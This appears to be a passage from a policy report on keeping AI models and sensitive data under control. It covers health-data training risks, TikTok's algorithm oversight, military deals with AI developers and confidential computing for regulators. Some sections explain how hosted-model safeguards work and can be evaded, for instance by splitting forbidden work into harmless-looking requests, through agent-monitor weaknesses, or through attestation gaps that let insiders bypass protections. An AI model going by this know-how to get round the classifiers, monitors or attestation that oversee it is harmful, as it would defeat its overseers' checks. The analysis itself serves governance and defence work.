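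Revealing that a patient's records were in the training data matters least for a model trained on a whole population, because almost everyone's records were. The greater concern with such a model is that someone who already knows a few facts about a patient could use it to learn others.

#### Ways to reduce the risk

The most direct guidance comes from Britain, where researchers call secure processing environments "trusted research environments". The *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) found that these facilities had no mature procedures for releasing trained models. Its draft recommendations call for researchers and operators to plan for release before training begins, and for operators to test a finished model's resistance to attack before releasing it.

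Some simple models, such as nearest-neighbour models, store their training records and compare each new patient with them. Releasing such a model means releasing the records, so a reviewer can refuse it without testing.

Testing can reveal a leak but can't prove that there isn't one, since someone may invent a better attack next year. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one person's record barely changes the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible set of outcomes S,

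P(the trained model is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(the trained model is in S, without it)

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formula no longer guarantees much. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, often most of all for small groups of patients, whom the method protects from exposure but who may then get worse advice. An access body that relied on it would have to choose a value of ε, and neither Article 73 nor the specification's 18 requirements give one.

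Training across borders makes the problem worse. The EU's health data network passes applications and dataset descriptions between countries, but not the records themselves (Sylla, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Technical specifications for Health Data Access Bodies*). Countries could send their data to one shared environment, or a developer could use federated learning, in which each country trains the model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the weights. Those changes can also reveal something about patients. With five countries and 100 rounds of training, 500 sets of changes would leave the environments, and no human reviewer could judge them all.

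#### What the law treats as personal

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents EU data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that each model needs its own assessment. To establish that a model is anonymous, its developer has to show that anyone using reasonable means would be very unlikely to extract personal data from the model or obtain them by asking it questions.

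The answer may also depend on who holds the model. A Council of the EU draft (2026) to further amend data protection law refers to court rulings that information is personal only for those who can realistically identify someone from it. The draft treats a legal ban on identifying people, such as the one in the health data regulation, as one reason to consider the risk of identification insignificant. On that reasoning, the model's weights could be non-personal for the company with the permit but personal for a stranger who downloads them and is under no such ban. An access body would then have to consider where the model might end up, as well as who is asking for it.

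There are several ways to let people use a model, and each leaves the access body with a different amount of control.

| How people use the model | Where the weights are | What the access body can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use it inside the environment | Inside | Stop all use |
| Hospitals send it questions over a controlled connection | Inside | Record and limit the questions, or cut a hospital off |
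| A named company gets a copy under contract | With the company | Penalise the company, without being sure that every copy is gone |
| Anyone can download it | Anywhere | Almost nothing |

Letting hospitals send questions to a model over a controlled connection seems to be the best compromise if the model might have memorised records. But that would require a service reliable enough for treating patients, and these environments are meant for research.

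Releasing the weights also weakens the limits on what the data may be used for. A permit holder may not use the data to set insurance premiums, choose between job applicants or target advertising. But an insurer that later buys or downloads the model has no permit that the access body could revoke. The access body could add a condition to the first company's permit, but would have trouble enforcing that condition against the third or fourth owner of a copy.

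### Foresight

Foresight predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained a national version inside NHS England's secure environment, and both the model and the patient records stayed there. The training data were de-identified records of about 57 million people, containing some 10 billion events such as diagnoses and hospital admissions.

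Some of the data came from family doctors, who had shared it for research on Covid-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them about using it to train an AI model. NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

The researchers had presented Foresight as Covid-19 research, and a model of the whole population's health could help show how the pandemic affected people with other illnesses. But the same model can predict many conditions unrelated to Covid-19. One can compare an ordinary study's research question with its permission. A general model can be used to answer questions nobody had thought of when permission was given, so its purpose is much harder to define.

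It is unclear whether the project has resumed. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) complains that a flagship project has claimed success for a model trained on patient records, but that the project's preprint shows no evidence of success. The post doesn't name the project, but the link leads to a passage about Foresight. The researchers have apparently written up their work, but that doesn't mean NHS England has let them continue. medConfidential campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, so it is not a neutral judge of the preprint.

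The doctors' bodies objected to how the data were used, not to a leak, so perfect logs, guards and encryption at NHS England would not have weakened their objection. Confinement makes the data harder to take, but it can't determine who may decide what the data are for, or whether permission for one kind of research covers another.

Confinement also did not settle whether Foresight had memorised patients' data. In May 2025 *New Scientist* reported that the team had not yet tested this. While the model stays inside the controlled environment, any memorised data could reach only the researchers who can use it. The question would become urgent if anyone proposed to let hospitals use Foresight or to release its weights.

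The EU regulation, which doesn't apply in England, lists the allowed purposes and obliges hospitals to supply the data, so a doctors' association couldn't block a project merely because nobody had consulted it. Access bodies must publish each permit within 30 working days, which would let critics object before much training had happened. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some public-interest work.

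An opt-out doesn't affect permits that access bodies have already issued. If a patient opts out a month after the treatment adviser's developer gets its ten-year permit, their records can stay in the training data for almost a decade, or longer if the access body extends the permit. Deleting the records when the permit expires won't remove what the model has learned from them. The only sure way to do that is to retrain the model without that patient's data, which the regulation's opt-out rules don't require.

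## Keeping a model inside: TikTok's algorithm and military AI

The leading AI companies rarely hand over the weights of their best models. Customers send requests to a data centre and get answers, much as hospitals could question a model like Foresight without holding a copy. This gives whoever runs the model control over it. But in the main American cases of 2026, whoever had that control was a company that part-owned the business it was checking, the AI developer itself, or a government that would not explain how it tests models.

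### What hosting changes

A request to a hosted model passes through software that the host controls, which identifies the account. A classifier may check the request for signs of forbidden use. If the request passes, the model answers, and another classifier may check the answer. The host can record both the request and the answer. It can also refuse a single request, close an account or replace the model for every customer overnight.

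Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out all of these checks, and the developer can't take the copy back.

Hosting confines a model's weights but not its outputs. A customer can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. This practice, known as distillation, copies some of the capability while the weights stay on the host's servers. A customer can also split a forbidden project into requests that look harmless individually. The host's control matters most while no open-weight model can do the same things. Lately, that period has lasted a few months.

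### Project Texas

TikTok's recommendation algorithm is an AI system that chooses which videos to show each user, based on what that person has watched, followed and commented on. It belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on American users or make ByteDance slip propaganda into their feeds. They were not trying to stop a secret model from escaping. To guard against both data loss and propaganda, a facility has to check the code that comes in as well as the data that goes out.

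TikTok's first answer was a plan called Project Texas. As TikTok described it in 2024, a separate American unit called US Data Security (USDS) would control access to user data and to the recommendation and moderation systems, all in Oracle's cloud. Oracle would inspect all source code before it could run there, compile the app's code into the program that phones run, and deliver it to the app stores. USDS's board would report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign ownership.

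A former employee told Fortune (2024) that USDS had its own version of the company's chat system in an Oracle data centre but rarely used it, because colleagues elsewhere couldn't join. Staff instead used a version that ByteDance controlled in China, and made their decisions there. The employee spoke anonymously for fear of losing shares in the company. If the account is right, much of the work of governing the confined servers happened on a system outside that confinement.

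Reviewing the code was an even bigger problem. A Justice Department official told a court in July 2024 that TikTok's algorithms contained an estimated two billion lines of code, and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites this testimony in a letter to TikTok's new American owners. To finish in three years, reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines every day, not counting updates.

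The official also concluded that no review could establish that TikTok would use its features for commercial rather than malicious ends. That seems right, because the same code can boost a video to please an advertiser or a government.

### The joint venture of January 2026

Congress rejected this kind of arrangement in April 2024. It required ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations or face a ban, and prohibited any continuing "operational relationship", including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while looking for a buyer. When his officials outlined a deal that included a licensed copy of the algorithm, a spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China objected that "there can't be any shared algorithm with ByteDance", according to the Associated Press' *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok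 algorithm* (2025).

The deal closed on 22 January 2026 with a licensed copy of the algorithm. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from the investor Silver Lake, sets out the new company's promises. The venture keeps American users' data in Oracle's cloud. It will retrain the algorithm on that data and keep the algorithm in the same cloud. It reviews source code with help from Oracle, its "Trusted Security Partner", and has the final say on content moderation.

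ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Duffy (2026), in *The deal to secure TikTok's future in the US has finally closed*, reports that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold a further stake of just over 30%. ByteDance's own TikTok companies still run advertising, marketing and online shopping on the American app.

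| | Project Texas | Joint venture | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | In Oracle's cloud, under a TikTok unit | In Oracle's cloud, under the venture | The venture bars ByteDance staff from direct access; a former employee alleges that they receive the results of searches |
| Algorithm | ByteDance's, running in Oracle's cloud | Licensed from ByteDance and retrained on American data | Retraining was under way in March 2026, with no published scope or end date |
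| Source code | Oracle inspects all of it before it runs | The venture reviews it, "assisted by" Oracle | Nothing on how much anyone has reviewed |
| Government oversight | The unit's board reports to a federal committee | None in the announcement | The Justice Department relied on a letter from the venture |

Ownership has changed a lot, but the technical safeguards, as written, are no stronger than before, and Oracle's duty to inspect code looks weaker. A White House official said in September 2025 that the government would have no seat on the venture's board.

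### What Markey wanted to know

Markey wrote to the venture on 29 May 2026, four months after the deal. He had opposed the 2024 law because he expected it to force TikTok off American phones, so he had no obvious wish to see the deal fail. But he found that the venture had released almost nothing about how its safeguards worked.

Markey asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would go on supplying and monitoring it. Reviewers would eventually finish checking a single copy, but they would never finish if updates kept arriving, and some updates can't wait for a review. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a change to the algorithm in an urgent security patch. The venture would have to install the patch before reviewing it properly, or leave users exposed during the review. Any controlled cloud that runs an outside supplier's software has the same problem, including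 one run by a hospital.

He also asked whether "retraining" covers the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, which data it would use, and when it must be done. The scope matters because such systems usually pick out candidate videos, remove those that break a rule, and then rank the rest. If ordinary code removes videos on some subject before the ranking, retraining the ranking model won't bring them back. Retraining on past viewing can also preserve any slant in the old algorithm, since people could watch only what it had offered them.

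MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) add, in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, that ByteDance's licence might forbid the venture from removing content controls that Chinese law requires. They expect the American owners to remove any propaganda if the licence lets them, which seems a fair guess. They still want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test what the algorithm recommends. Such tests would be more useful than reading code because they check for the harm directly.

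In a separate letter on the same day, Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether its employees would review the code themselves or only confirm that the venture had done so. He also asked whether Oracle would check the retraining. His staff had asked for briefings several times, and Oracle had refused to provide more information. He requested written answers from both companies by 18 June, but neither appears to have published any.

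### Answers since May

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated 16 July, is the closest thing to an official answer. In it, government lawyers concluded that the 2022 ban on installing TikTok on federal employees' work phones no longer applied. Vought (2026) then withdrew the guidance that had enforced the ban in *Rescission of M-23-13*, a memo from the White House budget office to all agencies.

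The lawyers relied on statements that the venture was retraining the algorithm and that it prohibited ByteDance's staff from directly accessing the data. Both statements came from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and the lawyers cite no government inspection. Their summary states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the letter, as they quote it, describes the retraining as still in progress.

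A former employee using the name John Doe gives a different account in a lawsuit against the president over the deal, set out by the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Ballou, 2026). Doe alleges that the venture's data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American user data. Doe also alleges that the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and debugging. If so, the general counsel's letter could still be accurate, because ByteDance wouldn't be accessing the data directly. In a secure processing environment for health data, those results would count as an export and be checked before release.

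Doe also alleges that the two companies share legal and personnel staff and jointly approve new features, including one that records users' precise location. Ballou adds that Apple's and Google's app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher. Anyone can easily check the listing, but it doesn't show who compiled the app. The allegations about data are untested. Doe lost his job and holds ByteDance shares that he says the deal made less valuable. In May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had filed too late and lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026).

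Politico's October reporting supports part of this account. As summarised in menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's teams on new features and moderation, and used its chat system. Politico presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities currently see American data or control what TikTok recommends. This is only partly reassuring, because a subtle change to a recommendation algorithm would leave little evidence outside the company.

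Congress has not received answers either. The venture's security chief had agreed to appear at a public roundtable in September, but the company pulled out, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). Levine's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026) reports that the company blamed unrelated lawsuits over child safety. The new date is 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information*, a Russian summary of a story from the news site of that name.

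### Oracle as overseer and owner

Oracle stores TikTok's data and helps to review its code. It also owns 15% of the venture, and one of its executives sits on the seven-member board. The venture earns a share of TikTok's American revenue in return for its technology and data services, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *TikTok's Prized Algorithm to Remain Under ByteDance Control*. Oracle therefore gains when TikTok does well, and would lose money if its reviewers delayed a popular feature, and far more if they announced that the algorithm was compromised. American accountants are barred from owning shares in the companies they audit because of similar conflicts of interest.

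An overseer with a stake has some advantages. Oracle may get access that an outside auditor would struggle to get, and it has a reason to prevent a Chinese influence campaign in its cloud, because the discovery of one would damage its business with banks and governments. But the same risk gives Oracle a reason to keep quiet about any campaign it finds.

It is unclear whether Oracle would be checking its own work. Patrick Lin, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, writes that Oracle will retrain the algorithm, but according to the press release, the venture will.

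Outside experts are also to audit and certify the venture's privacy and security programme, and an independent director chairs the board's security committee. But the standards named in the press release are for protecting data and systems, and a company could meet all of them while its algorithm quietly favoured one side of an argument. A regulator copying the arrangement would do better to keep Oracle as the host and appoint a reviewer who owns no part of TikTok.

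### OpenAI's classified deployment

Under an agreement reached on 27 February 2026, OpenAI supplies its technology to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and supervises its use. OpenAI had three limits, which it calls red lines: the department may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

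OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that hosting makes these limits enforceable. It says other developers have relied mainly on usage policies, written rules that a customer promises to follow, whereas OpenAI wants to be able to check compliance. Its models run only in the cloud, so the department can't install them on "edge devices", machines in the field such as drones. OpenAI considers that enough to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board.

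OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, the layers of protection around the model. It doesn't supply versions without safety training, and it runs classifiers that it can update when it learns of a new kind of misuse. Some of its engineers with security clearance work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

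On 2 March the two sides added wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI can supervise how its models are used much more closely than the cloud operators described earlier, which know only how many chips a customer uses. It can examine the requests and has people on hand who can ask what a request is for.

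### How far the limits reach

The contract is looser than the red lines. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department relaxed its policy, the ban would seem to narrow too. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the wording OpenAI has published, the clause on human control gives no date for those laws and policies, though one weapons directive is cited with its date, 25 January 2023.

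The surveillance clause has a similar weakness. It prohibits "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who gathered data on thousands of Americans while pursuing a foreign target could argue that the collection was incidental.

Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't rule out autonomous weapons as firmly as OpenAI suggests. A model in a data centre could pick targets from a drone's video and send back instructions by radio. An enemy could jam the connection, which is a good reason not to build a weapon that way, but someone still could. OpenAI would then have to rely on the classifiers and the contract, rather than the architecture, to prevent this use.

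Classifiers can misjudge a request because they lack the facts behind it. A request to summarise one person's movements looks the same whether that person is a foreign officer or a journalist in Ohio. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice the difference, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public. A few months later, METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

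It is also unclear from OpenAI's account who runs the machines. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the models would go into the department's classified network. If the department or one of its contractors controls the machines, OpenAI may need their cooperation to update a classifier or withdraw a model, which it could do alone if it hosted the model in its own data centre.

### Anthropic's refusal

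Ending the contract is OpenAI's last resort, and what happened to Anthropic suggests how damaging that could be. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the department's classified networks, through a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir. Anthropic insisted on two of the same limits as OpenAI, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department demanded that it allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

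The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic said it would challenge the label in court. Within hours the department reached its agreement with OpenAI, on conditions that *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls "functionally identical".

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions don't look identical in the published contract. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had rejected, and then added exceptions that mostly restate existing law. Anthropic had complained that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do, particularly in combining scattered public data into a picture of someone's life. The wording of 2 March on purchased data meets part of that complaint. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic did not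 deserve the label and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

In both cases, a private company decided what the armed forces could do with its model, and it could enforce those limits only through its own software and the threat to leave. Some people will worry that this gives a company too much say over an elected government, and others that it gives too little. No regulator took part in either case. A regulator could use the same technical arrangement, in which the host holds the weights and can update the classifiers, and cleared staff work on site. The regulator would need to be independent of both the supplier and the military customer, which neither agreement provides for.

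### When a government withdraws a model

Governments can also use a developer's control over a hosted model for their own ends. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

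The withdrawal is the clearest evidence so far that a government can take a leading model out of use. The government needed the cooperation of only one company and didn't have to own or enter a data centre, which settles a practical doubt about supervision through the cloud.

The legal basis was much weaker than the technical one. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

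Customers who relied on the two models had no say. A hospital that used one of them to advise on treatment would have had to replace it or do without for almost three weeks. Less than four months earlier, the same administration had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Because the government keeps its criteria secret, it is hard to dispel the suspicion that the June order was retaliation, though the timing doesn't show that it was. A law that gave a regulator this power would need to state the grounds for using it, set a time limit and let the developer appeal.

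### China's line between hosting and holding

China's commerce ministry distinguished between hosted and released models in a draft published on 16 October 2026. The draft would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

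The distinction makes sense for a government that wants to keep control. A customer in Brazil who sends requests to a data centre in China never gets the weights, and the Chinese authorities can have the service cut off at any time. Once a company installs the same model in São Paulo, that copy is subject to Brazilian law. By contrast, the American chip rule of November restricts foreigners' remote use of computing power even though the chips stay where they are. American officials worry about what a Chinese customer could train on those chips and then take home.

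China's approach has a drawback for foreign customers. If a Chinese developer couldn't get permission to install its best model in Europe, a European hospital would have to send patient data to China to use it.

TikTok's algorithm was an early test of such controls. China restricted the export of personalised recommendation algorithms in August 2020, shortly after Trump first moved against the app (The Straits Times, *A TikTok deal, finally*, 2026). The copy in Oracle's cloud is a Chinese model deployed overseas, and Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving the deal. Beijing could presumably have set conditions for its approval, which is one more reason to publish the licence.

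The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but officials could still refuse a licence. If Beijing began withholding the weights of new Chinese models, American and European hosts would keep their lead for longer, though they could not influence how long.

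## Proving what ran without revealing it

A European hospital that sends patient records to a cloud operator in China or elsewhere has to trust the operator not to read them. Confidential computing removes much of the need for that trust by using hardware to hide data and code from the operator, even while the machine is processing them. But an operator that can't see the work can't check it for a regulator. Two of the five premises therefore conflict: the operator has to see enough to judge compliance, and the arrangement has to gain more privacy than it loses.

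The same hardware can ease the conflict, because a chip can sign a report of which software it loaded. A regulator could then confirm, without seeing the data, that a machine runs an approved program. Apple, Google and Meta already use such reports to protect the users of their AI services. Researchers have so far produced prototypes and proposals for using them in regulation.

### From locked memory to a released key

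Suppose the hospital wants to run its treatment adviser on a rented server. On an ordinary server, the operator's software can read everything in memory. With confidential computing, which Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), the hospital sends its records only after several steps:

1. The server's processor creates a trusted execution environment, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It encrypts whatever the environment writes to memory, with a key that the operator's software can't reach. The operator still assigns memory and disk space but sees only scrambled data.
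2. As the environment starts, the processor measures the software. It computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The processor derives a signing key from a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip. On AMD's processors, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the key also depends on the version of the chip's internal software, so an outdated version produces a different key.
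4. The hospital's computer sends the environment a random number. The processor returns an attestation, a signed report that contains the measurement and the random number.
5. The hospital's computer checks that the manufacturer's certificates confirm the signature, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent. A different number would mean that someone was replaying an old report.
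6. If everything matches, the hospital's computer sends the records in a form that only the environment can decrypt. The model's developer can release the key to the weights in the same way.

In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured the checks at about 1.2 seconds for a processor and a graphics processor together, not counting network delays.

Confidential computing weakens the premise that an operator can both see and stop the work on its machines, because the operator can no longer see it. The operator can still stop the work by switching off the machine, blocking its network connection or refusing to start the environment, as Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* points out.

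It also doesn't protect against the approved program. If the hospital's software copies every patient record into a log and sends the log to an advertiser, the hardware will still protect the program while it does so.

### Graphics processors and the price of secrecy

Large AI models run on graphics processors, but for years only ordinary processors offered these protections. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor added them with a confidential mode that became generally available in June 2024, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In this mode the chip runs only internal software that Nvidia has signed and produces its own attestation. The environment on the ordinary processor checks that attestation, then opens an encrypted connection to the graphics processor.

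The chip also locks its debugging interfaces and performance counters, since a malicious operator could use them to spy. Heim and colleagues had wanted operators to read such counters to find out how much computing a customer does. Confidential mode therefore removes one of a regulator's better sources of this information, though a meter on the power cable should still work.

The H100 does not encrypt the direct links between graphics processors, a weakness for any model too large for one chip, but its successor, Blackwell, encrypts them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without confidential mode on a server with eight Blackwell B200s. With well-configured software, confidential mode slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight.

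Other measurements show much higher overhead. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 and found a throughput overhead of 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 requests at once.

| Chip | Work | Slowdown in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | Under 7% | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* |
| H200 | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
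| One B200, standard software | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four or eight B200s, well-configured software | Running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Software explains much of the spread. The encryption itself takes little time, but every command that the ordinary processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With one 9-billion-parameter model, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

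185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds therefore took 6.8. Developers can avoid most of this by bundling the commands. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Confidential computing slows training more because the chips constantly exchange results over the encrypted links. If the 10–13% slowdown held at a larger scale, a 90-day training run would take up to two weeks longer. It may not hold, because Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and they expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect without a large slowdown. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works on confidential computing. They measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

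*Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) dismissed trusted execution environments as impractical for large models because of their memory limits and slowness. The Blackwell figures refute that objection for running a model on one server, but it still holds for training a frontier model on thousands of servers.

Cryptographic methods could in principle replace the trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) estimates that homomorphic encryption and a related method need 100 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. Zero-knowledge proofs are also far too slow for large language models. A regulator that wants a usable method in the next few years will have to rely on trusted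 hardware.

### AI services that hide users' data from the provider

Companies have adopted confidential computing because customers want privacy, which is fortunate for regulators, who could never have paid to develop it themselves.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. Until this year it ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google's cloud, with Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Google would operate the machines without being able to read the requests. Apple alone approves the software, and its phones send data only to machines running approved software. Apple publishes that software for outsiders to inspect and keeps a record of every Google machine in the system, to make it harder for someone to add a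 tampered machine unnoticed. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

Google's similar service, described in *Private AI Compute*, powers suggestions and transcript summaries on its Pixel phones. It uses AMD's protections on ordinary processors, but for its own AI chips Google claims only security "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The security company NCC Group reviewed parts of the system in 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found a weakness that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request, though Google considered the risk low.

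WhatsApp's Private Processing is the most interesting of the three for a regulator. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a model has to read messages to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in trusted execution environments on AMD processors and H100s. The user's phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The internet company Cloudflare keeps a public log of the software Meta has released, and the phone compares the environment's attestation with this log before sending any messages.

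Meta has also tried to hide the results of any classifiers in the system, including the amount of traffic they produce, so it would not find out if one flagged a request as dangerous. By contrast, OpenAI can examine the requests under its arrangement with the Department of War. Meta's approach gives WhatsApp users much more privacy but removes most of Meta's chances to notice misuse.

#### An outside audit of WhatsApp's system

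Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight serious ones that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Several of the serious problems arose because the measurement left something out. The environment loaded some settings that could change its behaviour but did not affect the hash. A dishonest insider could have altered them, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the basic idea, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. A regulator that accepted attestations without an audit like this one could be checking a genuine signature on an incomplete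 description of what was running.

#### Protecting the weights as well

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that also protects the model. The design assumes that the model's owner, the customer and the cloud operator don't trust each other. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key service. When an environment starts, it sends its attestation to the service, which releases the key only if the software is on the approved list.

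The program inside the environment loads a model and passes requests to it. It contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its source code. They also need to know that the program on the machine came from that code. The safest way to check this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code and gets an identical file.

A developer could use this design to install a closed model on a hospital's server without giving the hospital readable weights. Patient records would stay in the building, and the developer could still prevent the model from restarting by withholding the key. This would reduce the trade-off between sending data to an outside host and giving up control of a copy of the weights, although the hospital would have physical possession of the machine.

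The key service is an obvious place for a regulator to exercise control. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping it offline until someone needs to start the model. If a regulator had to approve each release of the key, nobody could start a new copy without its consent, whoever owned the machines. Copies already running would continue until someone shut them down. The design document doesn't propose this role for regulators, and it warns that anyone who can edit the service's rules can in effect decrypt the weights. A regulator with that power would become a target for thieves.

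### Approving the program instead of reading the data

During a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Gloria Z proposed supervising the program that handles requests while keeping the requests private. Suppose a law requires AI services to screen every request for help with biological weapons. The regulator would examine a service's software, confirm that no request can reach the model without passing the filter, and record the software's hash. Later it could ask any of the service's machines for an attestation. If the company had removed the filter, the hash in the attestation would not match the one on record.

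The regulator would learn that the filter was in place for millions of conversations without reading any of them. An operator can learn much less from bills and power readings. Ansari suggests that the same method could show whether a developer ran a particular safety test, avoided a prohibited dataset or stayed below a limit on training. For each rule, however, the regulator would still have to check something that the attestation doesn't cover.

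| Rule | What the approved software must do | What the attestation can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Screen requests for dangerous uses | Send every request through a filter | Whether the filter catches the dangerous ones |
| Report the computing used | Count operations and sign the total | Work that someone does outside the environment |
| Test a model before release | Run the test and publish the score | Whether the test measures the danger |
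| Don't train on certain patient records | Record a hash of every file it reads | Whether someone altered the records first, which changes the hash |

The table also shows how a regulator could distinguish between the two customers from earlier, one training a weather model and the other training on virus genetics. Their bills were identical, but they would need different data, and approved training software could report which kind it had read. However, Ansari lists attestation of this quality on AI chips among the methods that need more research.

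When the filter flags a request, Gloria Z would pass it to another confidential system, which would decide what to do under its own approved rules, without a human having to read it. That protects innocent people whom the filter flags by mistake, but without human reviewers, nobody can notice a new kind of misuse that the filter misses. A law could instead let the software release flagged requests to human reviewers, as long as users knew. Users would lose some privacy, but far less than if the operator could read everything.

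### Attestable Audits

Researchers at Cambridge have built a system that covers both the test of a model and its later use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, start from a common deadlock: a developer won't hand its weights to an auditor, and the auditor won't hand over its test questions, because the developer could train the model on the answers. Their protocol has three steps:

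1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The developer loads its model into a trusted execution environment, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits. The environment then signs a record that links the hashes of the two versions.
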